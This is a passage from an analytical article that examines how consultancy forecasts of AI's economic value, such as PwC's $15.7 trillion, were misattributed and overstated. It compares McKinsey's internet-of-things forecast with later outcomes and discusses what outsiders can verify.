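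Some politicians were more careful. In a House of Lords debate in November 2018, Lord Hollick stressed the words "possible impact" because widespread adoption was still at an early stage (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate*, 2018). In March 2026, a British minister asked about AI and productivity cited the OECD instead of a consultancy (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The OECD's range for Britain was 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year.

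### How PwC's estimate became Bank of America's

Some coverage credited PwC's 2017 estimate of $15.7 trillion to Bank of America. At the end of February 2023, the bank's analysts compared the arrival of ChatGPT-like technology to an "iPhone moment", Fortune (2023) reported. EMARKETER's *AI's exponential advancement could spur $15.7T in economic growth by 2030* then described the $15.7 trillion as the bank's own prediction and did not mention PwC. PYMNTS's *Bank of America* also credited the bank. Readers who remembered PwC's study could have concluded that a second forecaster had reached the same figure.

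Bank of America's wording of the PwC estimate varied. The Bank of America Institute named PwC, gave the year and kept the qualifiers "could" and "up to". Merrill, the bank's wealth management business, told investors in an article titled *Artificial intelligence* that AI "will contribute more than $15 trillion".

The worst distortion is in Merrill's video *Artificial intelligence* (May 2024). A caption attributes the $15.7 trillion to *generative* AI and cites "PwC, 2017", but PwC made the estimate five years before generative AI came into wide business use.

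Two years later the same bank put AI's measured effect on productivity at 0.1% a year. Lichtenberg (2026), in *BofA says you'll be 10x more productive with AI*, reported that the bank expected this effect to grow as much as tenfold over the next decade, to about 1% a year. The headline misstated this as a tenfold increase in the reader's productivity.

Critics have been careless with the figure too. Mind Matters' *Are We Close to Peak AI Hype?* (2024) mocked "many consulting firms" for saying in 2017 that AI "will" provide gains of $16 trillion. The number came from PwC, which had called it a potential prize.

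### The charge of self-interest

Accenture, McKinsey and PwC all sell advice on using AI, so a large estimate of its value also helps advertise their services. PwC's British sales page, *Artificial Intelligence*, describes the $15.7 trillion as growth "that AI will provide by 2030" and promises the biggest share to "Those who take the lead now". It then offers the help of PwC's specialists. The sales page leaves out the caveats on PwC's methodology page, as journalists and bankers also did.

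MGI's 2018 paper gave executives a similar reason to hurry by estimating that companies slow to absorb AI could lose about a fifth of their cash flow. City AM's *AI to boost British GDP by a fifth in the next decade* repeated the warning to British readers. Its headline left out the "could" used in the article.

Jeffrey Funk, a technology consultant and former professor, was an early critic of the estimates from all three firms. In *AI and Economic Productivity* (2019), he wrote that such big numbers gave companies a powerful incentive to pursue AI "with or without help from McKinsey consultants". He also objected that McKinsey had based many of its estimates on start-ups' claims. One example was a predicted 10% improvement in energy efficiency, which he traced to the reported successes of DeepMind and the thermostat maker Nest. He found no evidence of important gains at other data centres.

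Funk then examined 40 well-funded American AI start-ups. Eight sold software to automate tasks, mostly office work, which he considered the most promising use. He thought only four of the eight might raise productivity much. Three of the others worked on sales and marketing, where one company's gain is often a competitor's loss.

His objection to the sources is stronger than his test. ACM SIGAI's *AI Revolution or Evolution* (2019), a reply on the blog of a computer scientists' association, complained that many of his examples "do not look like real AI". He also listed OpenAI, which he expected to need many years to produce specific useful products, but it released ChatGPT less than three years later.

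Acemoglu (2024) thought that neither theory nor data supported the optimism of forecasters such as MGI and Goldman Sachs. He did not accuse them of dishonesty, but *Consultants And Artificial Intelligence*, a November 2025 commentary in Scoop, called consultants' AI work a "confidence trick". Hamel and Zanini (2026), in *Closing the AI Hype Gap*, blamed Silicon Valley for claims that shaped policy discussions in Washington and Brussels and helped justify a boom in capital spending.

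McKinsey says that its partners pay for MGI's research and that no client commissions it. MGI also contributed the ITU paper without charge. This answers the suspicion that a customer bought a particular result, but a conflict of interest remains because the partners who pay for the research also earn money when companies ask for help with AI.

A conflict of interest doesn't prove bias, though. Better evidence would be errors that consistently favoured a firm's business, or estimates higher than those disinterested researchers made from the same data. Internal documents showing that managers had rejected lower figures would be stronger still, but none of the critics named here produced any.

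The evidence on whether commercial interests inflated the estimates is mixed. The consultancies' estimates are well above Acemoglu's, but so are those of Aghion and Bunel, who don't work for a consultancy. Facebook had an interest in making AI look valuable, yet it funded one of the lowest early estimates. MGI also expected machines to master language later than they did, which made AI look less urgent.

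The firms also publish discouraging results. A Fortune headline in January 2026 reported PwC research in which 56% were getting "nothing" out of adopting AI. But this is weak evidence of impartiality, because a company that has gained nothing from AI may be an ideal customer for a consultancy.

Deliberate exaggeration is therefore unproven. More likely, consultants overestimate how quickly others will adopt new technology because they work mostly with companies keen enough on it to pay for advice. McKinsey's record on an earlier technology fits this explanation.

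### McKinsey's forecast for the internet of things

The internet of things consists of objects with sensors connected to computers, such as a factory machine that reports when it needs repair. *The Internet of Things* (Manyika, Dobbs and colleagues, 2015), an MGI report, estimated that it could be worth $3.9 trillion to $11.1 trillion a year by 2025. The top of that range equalled about 11% of the world economy. Manyika and two co-authors, Bughin and Chui, later worked on MGI's AI estimates.

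*The Internet of Things* (Chui, Collins and Patel, 2021), written for McKinsey, compares the 2015 scenarios for 2020 with what users had gained by then and revises the forecast for later years.

| Value of the internet of things | 2015 estimate | 2021 estimate | Change (low end, high end) |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, 2020 | $1.1–3.6 trillion | $0.74–1.6 trillion | −32%, −56% |
| Factories, 2020 | $350–1,075 billion | $140–360 billion | −59%, −66% |
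| Vehicles, 2020 | $130–460 billion | $70–120 billion | −46%, −74% |
| Homes, 2020 | $60–100 billion | $90–160 billion | +48%, +59% |
| World, 2025 | $3.9–11.1 trillion | $2.8–6.3 trillion | −28%, −44% |
| World, 2030 | – | $5.5–12.6 trillion | – |

Chui and his co-authors wrote that the value captured from the internet of things by 2020, $1.6 trillion, was in the lower end of the range forecast in 2015. This is generous, because $1.6 trillion is the top of their own range for 2020, and elsewhere they put the value at $1.3 trillion. The bottom of their range, $0.74 trillion, is below anything in the 2015 forecast. If we compare the midpoints of the two ranges, the internet of things had delivered about half of what MGI expected.

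They attributed three quarters of the cut in the 2025 maximum to slower adoption, and the rest to smaller benefits where companies did use the technology. Changes in outside conditions, such as economic growth and the oil price, hardly mattered. The technology was generally good enough, but companies struggled with its cost, security, connecting incompatible systems and changing how people worked. Many were stuck in what the review calls "pilot purgatory", and 70% of manufacturers had been unable to get beyond pilots.

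Homes were the exception. In rich countries, use of robot vacuum cleaners and similar devices rose from 3% to 10%. A household can start using a robot vacuum cleaner without reorganising anything, much as an employee can start using a chatbot.

This precedent raises doubts about MGI's $13 trillion output estimate for AI. Companies stuck at the pilot stage would still count towards MGI's 70% adoption forecast, but the output estimate depends on deeper use.

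The lesson is limited because it comes from one technology, and the forecast was late rather than worthless. If value grows evenly between the revised figures for 2025 and 2030, it will reach the middle of the original 2025 range in about 2028. The 2020 result is also an estimate, which McKinsey made by asking experts to judge adoption and benefits, so the firm was evaluating its own forecast.

To its credit, McKinsey published the comparison and said in a post about the review that the new estimates predicted slower growth than the old ones. But the review's subtitle was "Catching up to an accelerating opportunity", and two of its three authors led the McKinsey business that advised clients on the internet of things and had served more than 350 large companies. The press also emphasized the new number over the shortfall, as in Axios' headline *Internet of Things projected to generate up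 to $12.6 trillion by 2030* (2021).

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can follow much of the reasoning behind the AI estimates but can't reproduce the totals.

| Estimate | What outsiders can examine | What they can't |
|---|---|---|
| MGI, January 2017 | Government data on occupations and their activities | The judgements behind each activity's rating |
| PwC, 2017 | Elasticities, scoring method and sensitivity tests | The full model as PwC ran it |
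| MGI, September 2018 | The adoption equation and the size of each channel | Individual survey answers and most of the evidence for the 71% deduction |
| McKinsey, 2021 (internet of things) | Ranges for each setting and the largest uses | The experts' individual estimates of adoption and benefits |

PwC was more open than MGI about its output model. It built the model on the Global Trade Analysis Project database, which covers 57 industries and 140 countries and is available to other researchers. PwC's *Economic impact of AI by 2030* describes the database and the baseline. An economist could therefore build a similar model and compare the results, but could not do the same for MGI's deduction for competition.

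None of these estimates came with probabilities, even where the firm gave a range or tested other assumptions. Chui and colleagues stated that their figures were "not adjusted for risk and probability". They also warned that the estimates for different uses overlap and are "not additive", yet their $12.6 trillion is the sum of the maximum values for nine settings.

If a forecast has no probability attached, readers can later see whether it missed but not whether the forecaster was overconfident. If MGI had given a 90% chance that the internet of things would be worth at least $1.1 trillion in 2020, and similar odds for 20 other forecasts, anyone could count how many came true.

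A target year is just as necessary for checking a forecast. The internet of things forecast named 2025, so readers could see whether it was late, but they can't do this with MGI's June 2023 estimate for generative AI, which Chui also led, because it has no date.
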